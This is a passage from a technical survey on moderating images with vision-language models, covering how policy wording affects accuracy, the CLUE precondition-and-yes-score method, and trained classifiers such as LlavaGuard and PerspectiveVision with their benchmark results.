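In one test of how a policy's presentation affects accuracy, GPT-4o-mini sorted 2,115 text requests for playlists into policy categories. Accuracy was highest with a version of the policy that used bullet points and sections and lowest with a wordy version, although the two meant nearly the same thing. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but produced different errors. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that switching between them had changed the verdicts on particular items.

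More words did help when they added information. Accuracy rose on average as Palla and colleagues put more facts and examples into the policy, though unevenly across categories, and detailed rules also helped on Bluesky posts. The best evidence involving images comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, who tested a VLM on adverts made up of text and a picture. They varied one section of an advertising policy and kept the rest. The F1 scores were:

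| Version of the section | Misrepresentation | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 |
| One sentence | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Drafted by a language model using web search | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Shortened version of that draft | 0.701 | 0.588 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| Written by experts | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 |

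A one-sentence rule was barely better than none, averaging 0.69 against 0.68. The experts' version had the largest advantage on finance claims, where the policy depends on the company's own disclaimer requirements, which a web search is unlikely to find. Shortening the machine-written draft lowered the score in three of the four categories. Wu and colleagues suspect that shortening removed rare qualifiers that the VLM needed for borderline adverts.

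Even a well-written policy is only one of the instructions a model follows. Neumann and colleagues point out that the model's developer usually gives it instructions too, and these take priority over the moderator's. They conclude that language models should only assist human moderators, partly because a model can't take responsibility when a user appeals. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings, collecting difficult cases to try on each new version, and recording every change to the prompt with the reason for it.

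### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a platform starts with "no disturbing images of injuries" and, like Bluesky, wants to allow combat sports and fiction. Its policy team might rewrite the rule like this:

> An image breaks this rule if it shows a person or animal with an open or bleeding wound, and the blood and exposed flesh cover an area larger than that person's or animal's face. Boxing and martial arts contests, drawings, paintings and animations are exempt.

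The size of the area is a parameter that the team can adjust. Split into preconditions, the rule becomes:

1. A person is visible OR an animal is visible, AND
2. that person or animal has an open or bleeding wound, AND
3. the blood and exposed flesh on that body cover an area larger than its face, AND
4. the image does NOT show a boxing or martial arts contest, and is NOT a drawing, painting or animation.

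The team can then work through borderline cases by hand, before using any model:

| Image | Open wound? | Larger than the face? | Exempt? | Verdict under the rule | Verdict the team wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a bleeding scraped knee | Yes | No | No | Safe | Safe |
| Cyclist with blood over face and chest | Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Boxer in the ring with blood over face and chest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
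| Actor in gory film make-up | Appears so | Yes | No | Unsafe | Safe |
| Drowned person without a wound | No | No | No | Safe | Unsafe |
| Deer with a large gunshot wound, beside a hunter | Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe | Not yet decided |

The exceptions don't cover the actor. Exempting film scenes would help when a set or caption makes the fiction obvious, but a close-up of realistic make-up may need human review. The drowned body probably needs a separate rule on corpses, since stretching the definition of a wound to cover it would make the current rule vague again. Only the policy team can decide how to treat the deer.

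To check the wording, the team could adapt a method that Chakrabarti and colleagues used on text. They had a language model rephrase a policy as thoroughly as possible without changing its meaning, then used an automated tool to label the same material under both versions. People reviewed only the items whose labels differed and clarified the policy, repeating the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9. For images, a rephrased rule might say "broken skin" instead of "open wound", and a stitched cut might then get different verdicts. The team would then know to specify whether closed wounds count. This method would not have found the problem with the actor, because the model would flag the image under both versions.

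## From rules and an image to a verdict

Once a team has written its rules, it can paste the whole policy into one prompt or ask the model about each rule separately. It can also take a one-word answer or have the model write out its reasoning first. These choices matter a lot, at least with older models. Wang and colleagues found that one small VLM caught 32% of violations when given the whole policy in one prompt, and 91% when they used CLUE.

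### The test images

Those figures come from OS Bench (Objective Safety Bench), a set of generated images that Wang and colleagues made to test CLUE. Nine of its 14 rules concern nudity, kissing, bathing or suggestive poses, and five concern fire, injury and death. Each rule has 40 to 60 unsafe images and as many "borderline safe" ones, about 700 of each in total. None of the rules covers hate symbols, drugs or text in images.

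Half of the images in OS Bench are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 0.67. A model that caught half of the violations with no false positives would get the same score, though most platforms would find the second model far more useful.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. For the rule on women's breasts, the only starting prompt for the safe images was "A nude man", and a picture of a nude man could easily break the rules on genitalia or buttocks. Filtering out images that didn't match their prompts wouldn't have removed such pictures, since they do match.

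### Asking in one prompt

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on four open VLMs. One gave no policy and asked only whether the image showed anything inappropriate for public viewing. The other contained all 14 rules. They ran each prompt twice, once asking for a direct yes or no and once telling the model to think step by step. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | InternVL2-76B |
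|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy, direct answer | 0.683 | 0.267 | 0.763 | 0.691 |
| No policy, reasoning first | 0.466 | 0.670 | 0.491 | 0.687 |
| Whole policy, direct answer | 0.534 | 0.487 | 0.705 | 0.846 |
| Whole policy, reasoning first | 0.403 | 0.573 | 0.410 | 0.809 |
| CLUE | 0.866 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.949 |

The number at the end of each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. Giving the largest model the whole policy raised the F1 of its direct answers from 0.691 to 0.846, and CLUE raised F1 further, to 0.949. But giving the policy to Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B made their direct answers worse, for opposite reasons.

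Given the whole policy, Qwen2-VL-7B became too lenient. Its recall fell from 55% to 37%, while its false positive rate fell from about 6% to under 1%. LLaVA's recall stayed at 80%, but its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 47%. (These false positive rates follow from the published recall and accuracy if half of the images are unsafe.) InternVL2-8B was also very lenient, flagging under 1% of safe images. Liao and colleagues found that models moderating text also usually let more through when given many rules at once.

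Step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 in six of the eight comparisons and helped only InternVL2-8B. Its effect varied widely between rules. When InternVL2-76B reasoned about the whole policy, its recall on the rule about spread legs rose from 56% to 88%, but its recall on the rule about women's breasts fell from 85% to 15%. A team that tests reasoning on only two or three rules could therefore misjudge its effect on the rest.

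CLUE's advantage varies by rule too. For InternVL2-76B, the accuracy on seven of the rules was:

| Rule against showing | Whole policy, direct answer | Whole policy, reasoning first | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing with teeth exposed | 54.4% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| Kneeling with an open mouth | 66.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% |
| Legs spread in swimwear | 78.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Women's breasts | 85.8% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
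| Internal organs | 100.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Injuries indicating imminent death | 100.0% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| Decaying bodies | 95.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |

Across all 14 rules, CLUE beat the direct answer on nine, tied on two and did worse on three. It gained most on the rule against kissing with teeth exposed, which people would be unlikely to guess from a general idea of what is unsafe. Of the five rules about fire, injury and death, the single prompt matched or beat CLUE on the three in the table, but CLUE was more accurate on the other two, which cover people or animals on fire (93.6% against 88.2%) and deaths from weapons (87.5% against 76.3%).

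No baseline prompts the model with each rule separately and accepts its yes or no, which is the first thing many developers would try. The closest is a version of CLUE that doesn't split rules into preconditions but keeps everything else. With InternVL2-8B, it was 82.7% accurate, compared with 65.9% when the whole policy was in one prompt. Checking the rules separately may account for a good part of that gain, but the experiment can't show how much.

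### Dropping irrelevant rules and scoring the rest

CLUE first skips rules that have nothing to do with the image. It embeds the image and the text of each rule with CLIP, and drops a rule if the cosine similarity is below 0.22. On OS Bench, this removed 67% of the rules, leaving an average of four or five of the 14 per image, and kept 96.6% of the rules that images had broken. CLIP is much smaller than a VLM, so this check takes little compute.

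The 0.22 threshold applies only to this version of CLIP. With SigLIP, a similar pair of encoders, Wang and colleagues used thresholds between −0.05 and 0.05. The choice of encoder also affects how many violated rules the filter drops. Wang and colleagues got the best results with LongCLIP, a variant built for longer texts, which dropped 73.7% of the rules but only 1.7% of the violated ones. The VLM never checks a dropped rule, so an image that breaks one can be flagged only if it also seems to break one of the remaining rules.

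For each remaining rule, CLUE goes through the preconditions and asks the VLM whether the image meets each one, Yes or No. It doesn't use the written answer. It takes the probabilities that the model gives to the two words and computes the yes-score:

$$y = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model assigns 30% probability to "Yes", 45% to "No" and the rest to other tokens, the yes-score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45), or 0.40. The model needs to produce only one token, and the score shows how close it was to the other answer.

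The division can hide a refusal, though. If a model is about to apologize and refuse, it might give "Yes" 0.4% and "No" 0.6%, which also makes a yes-score of 0.40. A moderator should check that the sum of the two probabilities is substantial. Yes-scores also require access to token probabilities, which not every commercial provider offers.

The obvious cut-off is 0.5, the point where "Yes" becomes more likely than "No". Wang and colleagues found two biases that make it unreliable.

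### Expectations from language

A VLM's answer depends partly on how plausible the question sounds, regardless of what the image shows. When Wang and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B whether images showed bloody injuries that indicate imminent death, it gave yes-scores below 0.5 to a large share of the images that did. They attribute the low scores to training data that make such injuries seem very unlikely.

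CLUE measures this expectation by removing the visual tokens, keeping the text and computing the yes-score again. This new score, $p$, depends only on the question and the model, so a team can compute it once for each precondition and reuse it for every image.

CLUE then looks at how far the image moved the score from $p$. It rejects the precondition if the image lowered the score by more than 30% of $p$:

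$$y - p < -0.3p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y < 0.7p$$

It accepts the precondition if the image closed more than 80% of the gap between $p$ and 1:

$$y - p > 0.8(1 - p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y > 0.8 + 0.2p$$

Scores between the two thresholds remain undecided for now. Some examples:

| Score without the image ($p$) | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
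| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

The threshold for accepting is never below 0.8, so the correction doesn't turn a low score into a "Yes". It helps with violations that score too low by not rejecting them too early. If $p$ is 0.05, a score of 0.10 is enough to leave the question undecided. But if $p$ is 0.8, CLUE rejects a score of 0.55, which the simple cut-off would have accepted.

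### Associations with the rest of the image

The second bias comes from things elsewhere in the picture. Wang and colleagues show an image of an animal with blood on its legs and on the ground but no cut to its throat. InternVL2-8B answered that the image broke a rule against showing animals with slit throats. A model may also give a high yes-score to "the buttocks are unclothed" when a person is bare-chested but wearing trousers, because bare chests and bare buttocks often appear together in its training data.

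To test for this, CLUE removes the part of the image that the precondition is about. A language model first picks out the central object. For "The person has their teeth exposed", for example, it picks "teeth". An object detector called OWLv2, which finds things from a written description, then locates the object. CLUE removes that region and computes the yes-score again. Call the new score $y_c$. If

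$$y - y_c > 0.6$$

then the high score mostly depended on the object itself, and CLUE accepts the precondition. It runs this test only if the detector's confidence is above 0.05.

The test has a limited effect on the bias because it can accept a precondition but not reject one. The published algorithm also runs the test after the comparison with $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and blood on the ground raises the yes-score for a slit throat to 0.95. Because that is above 0.84, CLUE accepts the precondition without checking what happens when the throat is removed.

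Cropping probably helps more with this problem, though only for small objects. If the detector finds the object and it fills less than 1% of the image, CLUE computes the yes-score on a crop around it. The crop was meant for details such as mouths, but it also removes most of the surroundings.

### One image from start to finish

In one example, the rule prohibits bloody injuries that indicate imminent death, and the image shows a dog bleeding from the neck. The rule passes the CLIP filter. The VLM easily accepts the first two preconditions, that an animal is visible and that it has bloody injuries. For the third, that the injuries indicate imminent death, the score is 0.2 without the image and 0.40 with it.

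A simple cut-off at 0.5 would reject the third precondition and pass the image as safe. Under CLUE, the score of 0.40 falls between the rejection threshold of 0.14 and the acceptance threshold of 0.84, so the precondition is neither rejected nor accepted. Removing the wound can't decide whether the precondition holds, because the score could drop by at most 0.40 and CLUE requires a drop of more than 0.6.

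CLUE therefore has the VLM first reason through the question in writing, in any format. It then prompts the VLM again to summarize its verdict and the reason in JSON, which software can read. If the verdict is yes, meaning all three preconditions hold, CLUE flags the image and lists this rule as broken. Otherwise, the image is safe under this rule, and CLUE moves on to the next.

An image that scores 0.70 on the third precondition might not need written reasoning. If removing the wound lowered the score to 0.05, a difference of 0.65, CLUE would accept the precondition immediately. If the score fell only to 0.55, something else in the picture would be keeping it high, and CLUE would move on to written reasoning. Only scores above 0.6 can pass the removal test, so every undecided score of 0.6 or lower goes to written reasoning.

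### What each step contributes

Wang and colleagues removed steps from CLUE one at a time, using InternVL2-8B. The accuracies were:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CLUE | 87.4% |
| Without splitting rules into preconditions | 82.7% |
| Without written reasoning | 82.5% |
| Without the corrected yes-scores | 66.6% |
| For comparison: whole policy in one prompt, direct answer | 65.9% |

Without the corrected scores, CLUE was hardly better than a single prompt. The paper doesn't specify what replaced them in that test, which makes the 21-point gap hard to interpret. The gap measures the value of the correction if CLUE fell back on the plain 0.5 cut-off, but if it used written reasoning for every precondition instead, the gap reflects this model's poor reasoning more than the value of the correction. The score distributions show that many images that met a precondition scored below 0.5,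 so the correction probably helped a lot either way.

Written reasoning mainly reduced false alarms. Wang and colleagues report that it raised precision from 76.2% to 84.9%, although only 3.2% of preconditions reached this step. Each image comes with many preconditions, so this still averages more than one round of reasoning per image. Reasoning worked much better here than in the single prompts, perhaps because the model had only one simple question to answer.

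The removal test contributed least. It raised recall from 90.5% to 91.2% and reduced the average number of written reasonings per image from 1.32 to 1.16. Both effects are to be expected, since the step can only accept preconditions. It also requires an extra model, the object detector, and another query to the VLM.

### How false alarms add up

Asking about rules separately gives the model more chances to flag a safe image, because one wrong "Yes" on any rule is enough. If each of 14 rules has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the share of safe images flagged is

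$$1 - 0.99^{14} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. To keep the total at 1%, each rule would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%. In practice the errors overlap, so the total will usually be lower than 13%.

The CLIP filter also helps. With four or five rules left, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 4% or 5%. That is probably too optimistic, because the filter removes the rules that look least relevant to the image, which were the least likely to cause false alarms anyway.

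On OS Bench, CLUE with InternVL2-76B flagged about 6% of the borderline safe images, compared with 9% when the same model got the whole policy in one prompt. With InternVL2-8B, CLUE raised the rate from under 1% to 16%. Its F1 was still much higher because recall rose even more, but on a platform where nearly all images are safe, the extra false positives could outweigh that gain. The rate should be lower on ordinary photographs than on images designed to be borderline.

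The more recent *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested Shieldstral, a small guard model, on Bluesky posts. The researchers asked it ten separate questions about each post, one per type of violation, and flagged the post if any yes-score reached 0.5. Shieldstral flagged 34.2% of random posts, of which only 2.7% were unsafe. If the ten questions were independent, a false positive rate of about 4% on each would produce this flag rate.

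Mistral Small 3.2, a general-purpose VLM that got the whole policy in one prompt, flagged 9.7% of the same posts. It also missed more unsafe posts: its recall was 88%, compared with 96% for Shieldstral. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate questions, because the models also differ in training and size (24 billion parameters against 3 billion). But it does show how badly a fixed cut-off of 0.5 can work when a moderator applies it ten times.

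### What newer models still need

CLUE's published results are for models from 2024, and they already suggest that stronger models benefit less from its method. With InternVL2-8B, CLUE's F1 was 0.39 higher than that of a single prompt containing the whole policy. With the larger InternVL2-76B, the gap was only 0.10.

Models from 2026 can make good use of a long policy in one prompt. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, adding detailed rules to short definitions of each violation roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. LLaVA, by contrast, had flagged more safe images on OS Bench when given the policy. Refusals have also become rare. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused to judge 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and a smaller share in most other tests. The open models never refused.

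That study's prompt numbers the types of violation and tells the model to return only the best match, with a confidence from 1 to 5. This is enough for a verdict of safe or unsafe, but not for a full list of broken rules. Asking for the full list at once may not work well either. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when every violation counted equally and 0.54 when every type of violation counted equally, because it found common violations such as insults but missed rarer ones in the same text. A platform that has to tell users every rule they broke may therefore still want to ask separate questions, though *GMP* doesn't test whether that would work better.

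Long policies with fine distinctions remain difficult. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models seven policies in one prompt, one for each type of risk, and chose images for which the right answer depends on the policy's exact wording. Averaged over the two halves of the test, accuracy was 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67.8% for GPT-5.4, 74.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 89.0% for people. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash already have successors, which may do better.

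Song and colleagues' labelling method suggests another use for preconditions. Three VLMs answered questions about visible facts in each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then took the majority answer to each question and applied the policy as fixed logic. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, though agreement doesn't prove that they are right. People who judged a sample of the images themselves matched the resulting labels 88% to 90% of the time. A moderation system could work the same way, using the model only to identify what the image shows.

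Models still struggle to combine rules. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke public platform policies into 93 simple rules and 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another or applying only if another is met. They asked ten models to identify these relations, and the best got a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across relation types) of 64.8 out of 100. A model might apply an exception correctly without identifying the relation, so errors on this task don't necessarily lead to wrong verdicts. But they are a reason to have a person check any preconditions that a language model has written.

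Lu and colleagues also tested whether models notice when an image and its caption don't contain enough information to decide, for example because the purpose of the post is unknown. The best score was 64.5, and neither explicit rules nor prompts for step-by-step reasoning reliably helped. CLUE doesn't address this, since every precondition ends in a yes or a no. A team could have a human review images that remain undecided after the score comparisons.

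The evidence on reasoning is still mixed. Song and colleagues ran two Qwen3.5 models with and without their built-in thinking mode. Thinking raised the 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.2% to 67.2% and its F1 from 48.1 to 52.4, but took over a hundred times as long. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 62.8% while its F1 fell from 47.4 to 31.6, which suggests it flagged far fewer images, including unsafe ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a guard model trained to give only a label matched one that reasons first, though the task was moderating AI responses, not uploaded images. Using reasoning only for undecided cases, as CLUE does, still looks sensible.

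It is less clear whether current models need the corrected yes-scores. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the plain yes-score, without comparing it to a score produced without the image. But its developers trained it on 54.1 million samples, pairing the same content with both questions whose answer was yes and questions whose answer was no. About 30% of the questions on images were reversed, such as whether an image is safe from violence. This should weaken the link between a question's wording and the answer. A prompted model hasn't had that training, so Shieldstral's design is little evidence that prompted models can do without the correction.

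A team can easily check whether its own model needs the correction. It can ask the model each precondition without an image to get $p$, then look at the yes-scores on its development set. If nearly all the violations score above 0.5 and nearly all the safe images score below it, the correction is unnecessary. If the violations of one rule mostly score 0.3, the model probably detects them to some extent, and a corrected threshold or written reasoning could recover them.

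For a current model, it makes sense to start by putting the whole policy in one prompt and asking for a short answer, then measure recall and false positives for each rule. Rules with poor results can get their own question, and then preconditions if that isn't enough. The CLIP filter is useful only when there are many separate questions, and the removal test is the easiest step to leave out.

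## Training a safety classifier, and its results under its own policy

LlavaGuard is a good example of a trained classifier because its developers published the policy, the labelled images and the model weights. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (*LlavaGuard*, 2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, an open general-purpose VLM, to judge images against a written safety policy. They trained versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

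### How LlavaGuard learns its policy

The policy has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. Each category lists what an image should not contain and what it can. Under weapons and drugs, for example, an image should not promote alcohol, but it can show weapons in a legal and safe context.

Helff and colleagues started with the Socio-Moral Image Database, the rated pictures used to train Q16. It has many violent images but almost no sexual ones, so they added pictures from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100. People then gave each image a category and one of four ratings, from "highly unsafe" to "generally safe". The four ratings allow separate tests on borderline images, but the model labels images only as "safe" or "unsafe".

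The training data also include a written explanation for each verdict. Collecting thousands of explanations from people would have taken too long, so a LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters wrote them. When the developers gave a model only the image and the policy, its explanations were often incoherent or ignored the policy, so they filled in the human rating and category first and left only the explanation for the model to complete. They call the results guided rationales. LlavaGuard also gives its rating before its explanation.

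Helff and colleagues also wanted LlavaGuard to follow the policy in its prompt instead of memorizing the default one. They made copies of unsafe images, called policy exceptions, and paired them with prompts that allow the violated category, so the correct answer becomes "safe". For example, a photograph of someone smoking cannabis is unsafe by default but safe if the prompt allows everything under weapons and drugs.

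Training on exceptions alone could teach the model to answer "safe" whenever the prompt allows any category. The developers therefore made other copies that allow up to three categories the image doesn't violate, so the answer stays "unsafe". The model then has to check whether the category the image violates is among those allowed. All these changes switch a whole category on or off, so the training has no examples of finer changes, such as allowing cannabis but no other drugs.

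The dataset has 5,466 samples, of which 3,242 use the default policy. Helff and colleagues trained on 4,571 samples and held out 824 for the final test. No test image appeared in training. Each training run took less than four hours on five A100 graphics processors.

### LlavaGuard's own test

To measure how well a model follows policy changes, Helff and colleagues compute the policy exception rate (PER), the share of policy exceptions that the model correctly calls safe. They combine it with balanced accuracy (BA) into a policy exception score (PES), the harmonic mean of the two:

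$$\text{PES} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{PER} \cdot \text{BA}}{\text{PER} + \text{BA}}$$

A PES around 67% can be misleading because it may come from a model that hardly flags anything. A model that labels every image safe gets every exception right, so its PER is 100%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, which gives a PES of 67%.

The results on the held-out test are below. The false positive rates and PERs are not in the paper but were calculated from its published scores.

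| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | PER | PES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91.4% | 10% | 90.8% | 89% | 89.9% |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 86.7% | 9% | 88.7% | 86% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 56.0% | 10% | 72.9% | 82% | 77.3% |
| ImageGuard | 83.3% | 41% | 71.0% | 17% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the base model | 29.2% | 8% | 60.8% | 72% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6% | 0% | 50.3% | 100% | 66.9% |

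Given the same policy, GPT-4o missed 44% of the unsafe images and LlavaGuard-7B missed 9%. The two models wrongly flagged about the same share of safe samples, so the difference in recall accounts for almost all of LlavaGuard-7B's 18-point lead in balanced accuracy. Training mattered far more than size. The 0.5-billion-parameter LlavaGuard beat the untrained 7-billion-parameter model by 28 points, while LlavaGuard-7B was only two points better than the smaller LlavaGuard.

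The PERs show which models used the exceptions. A model unaffected by exceptions still gets some of them right, because it would have missed the violation anyway. ImageGuard, another guard model, missed 17% of unsafe images and got 17% of exceptions right, as expected if the exceptions had no effect on it. The base model missed 71% and got 72% right, so the exceptions had little or no effect on it either. GPT-4o missed 44% but got 82% right. If the exception images resemble the other unsafe ones, the exceptions changed the verdict on about two thirds of the images GPT-4o would otherwise have flagged, and on nearly nine tenths of those LlavaGuard-7B would have flagged.

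Llama Guard 3 Vision labeled almost everything safe. Meta trained it to screen conversations between people and AI systems, usually for harmful requests, so a violent photograph without such a request may not count as a violation. The result is a good reason not to use this model for uploaded images, but it is weak evidence of how well the model screens conversations.

Q16 had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, only three points below GPT-4o. Some of the test images came from the collection Q16 had trained on, so its score may be too high. OpenAI's moderation service scored 66.9%. Its published recall and precision don't fit the same 824 samples, so its results probably come from a subset.

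### What the labels teach beyond the written rules

The same team wrote the policy and produced the training and test labels. LlavaGuard could therefore learn how these labellers interpreted the rules, while GPT-4o had only the written policy.

Two of the published rationales show how much this could matter. One is for an image of a person holding a bottle of alcohol, which the labellers had rated unsafe although the policy only prohibits promoting alcohol. The other is for an image of a couple in public, one with a hand on the other's buttocks, which the labellers had rated unsafe under a rule that prohibits "sexually explicit" content but permits affection. A prompted model that rated both images safe would arguably be following the written policy, but the test would count two errors.

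Nobody has measured how much of the 18-point gap comes from such images. A team could estimate it by adding the labellers' unwritten rules to the prompt and rerunning GPT-4o. If the gap shrank a lot, the classifier's advantage came mostly from learning rules through the labels that the written policy had left out.

LlavaGuard was also less accurate on borderline images (87.8%) than on clearly safe or clearly unsafe ones (93.9%). The base model scored 56.4% and 65.3% on the same two groups. Training on the labels therefore raised accuracy by about 30 points on both, which suggests that LlavaGuard learned more than how to classify borderline images. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels limit how well even a very good model can score on this test.

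The researchers also tried LlavaGuard on images from outside the test. Three of their colleagues each reviewed its verdicts on 105 images from several collections of real and AI-generated images, and agreed with 88% of the verdicts. This agreement is encouraging but probably inflated, because the reviewers saw LlavaGuard's verdict and its reason before giving their own opinion.

### UnsafeBench and the models of its time

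Qu and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2024 using the UnsafeBench benchmark. GPT-4V had the best overall F1, 0.709, without training on the benchmark. The model is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

Most of the older classifiers covered too little of the policy to compete. Of the 11 categories, Q16 covers nine and MultiHeaded, a small classifier trained on AI-generated images, covers five. LAION's detector covers only sexual content and harassment, and NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter cover only sexual content. Qu and colleagues worked this out from each classifier's documentation and training data, then tested it only on the categories it covers. The F1 scores for Q16 and two prompted VLMs were:

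| Category | Q16 | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.210 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | 0.189 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | not covered | 0.780 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | 0.519 | 0.780 |
| Deception | 0.652 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| Political | 0.482 | 0.266 | 0.780 |
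| Health | 0.498 | 0.575 | 0.492 |
| Spam | not covered | 0.054 | 0.537 |

Even on sexual images, GPT-4V did better than the specialized classifiers. The best of them, the Stable Diffusion filter, scored 0.785.

GPT-4V caught more of the hateful images than Q16, 86% against 69%, but its F1 was lower because it also flagged 43% of the safe images in the category, compared with 17% for Q16. The error rates and F1 scores imply that only about one in six of these images was hateful. With so few hateful images, even a moderate false positive rate produces more false positives than correct flags, and flagging every image would give an F1 of only about 0.28. Some of the difference in scores between categories in the table may therefore come from the proportion of unsafe images in each.

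Both models missed 58 of the hateful images, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic cartoon known as the Happy Merchant. Labelled examples can supply the specific knowledge needed to recognize the cartoon, but a prompt that describes it could too.

### The drop on AI-generated images

Several classifiers did worse on UnsafeBench's AI-generated images than on its images from the web:

| Classifier | Category | F1 on web images | F1 on AI-generated images |
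|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | Sexual | 0.674 | 0.866 |

MultiHeaded probably did better on AI-generated images because it had trained on them. LAION's detector, NudeNet and Q16 had all trained on real-world images. But training can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA had no safety training on either kind of image and still scored 0.19 higher on the AI-generated ones. The two sets also contain different images and different proportions of unsafe ones.

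Qu and colleagues found many artistic images and many grids of four or nine small pictures among the errors. To test whether these features caused the errors, they made oil-painting and grid versions of web images that the classifiers had judged correctly. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style got stronger or the grid got finer. After they removed altered images whose content had changed, only 17 originals and 153 variations remained, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't show how large the effect is.

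A platform could reduce this problem by adding such images to its training set, but it would have to keep adding them because image generators change much faster than photography does.

### PerspectiveVision at home and elsewhere

Qu and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench and tested them on the rest. Their main classifier, PerspectiveVision, is a version of LLaVA fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

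Like LlavaGuard, PerspectiveVision takes its categories from the prompt. During training, Qu and colleagues shuffled the categories and randomly removed irrelevant ones. They also paired unsafe images with category lists that left out the violated category and labelled those pairs "safe".

For comparison, they trained two kinds of small classifier on CLIP. One adds a trained layer on top of the image embeddings for each category, a method called linear probing. The other learns an embedding for each class from the labels, as Q16 does. They then tested all of these, along with GPT-4V, on five outside datasets. The F1 scores were:

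| Model | UnsafeBench test images | Outside datasets, published average | Outside datasets, simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| CLIP with linear probing | 0.859 | 0.752 | 0.703 |
| CLIP with learned class embeddings | 0.687 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4V, prompted | 0.717 | 0.830 | 0.789 |

The last column is the mean of the five published scores, which differs from the published average for three of the models. PerspectiveVision's advantage over GPT-4V fell from 0.127 on UnsafeBench to 0.006 outside it by the published averages, or to 0.026 by the means in the last column.

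Linear probing had the best score on UnsafeBench, ahead of a fine-tuned VLM, but the worst on the outside datasets. A team that tested only on its own held-out images would have picked it. That could be the right choice if the platform's future images and rules resemble the training set, since a linear-probing classifier is much smaller than a VLM.

The outside datasets differ from UnsafeBench in both their images and their definition of "unsafe", so the drop doesn't show which difference mattered more. Three of the datasets, which cover nudity, self-harm and violent behaviour, are also fairly easy for VLMs. PerspectiveVision and GPT-4V both scored above 0.9 on each.

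Fine-tuning also made the model more resistant to altered images. Qu and colleagues took images that each model had classified correctly and altered them using random noise and three kinds of attack that calculate tiny changes meant to reverse the classification. PerspectiveVision still classified 95% of the altered UnsafeBench images correctly. LLaVA without fine-tuning classified 73% of the altered web images and 67% of the altered AI-generated ones correctly.

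### The guard models of 2026

The newer guard models are trained on far more data, and their developers increasingly use other models to produce or check the labels. Three examples show how much the training sets can differ.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million samples, but only 4.5 million include images. According to *Shieldstral*, public datasets of unsafe images are small and few, so Mistral added ordinary pictures from image-classification and object-detection datasets as safe examples. A language model wrote about 2,000 versions of the questions, based on 14 kinds of violation. Another model then scored every image-question pair, and Mistral removed those that looked mislabelled.

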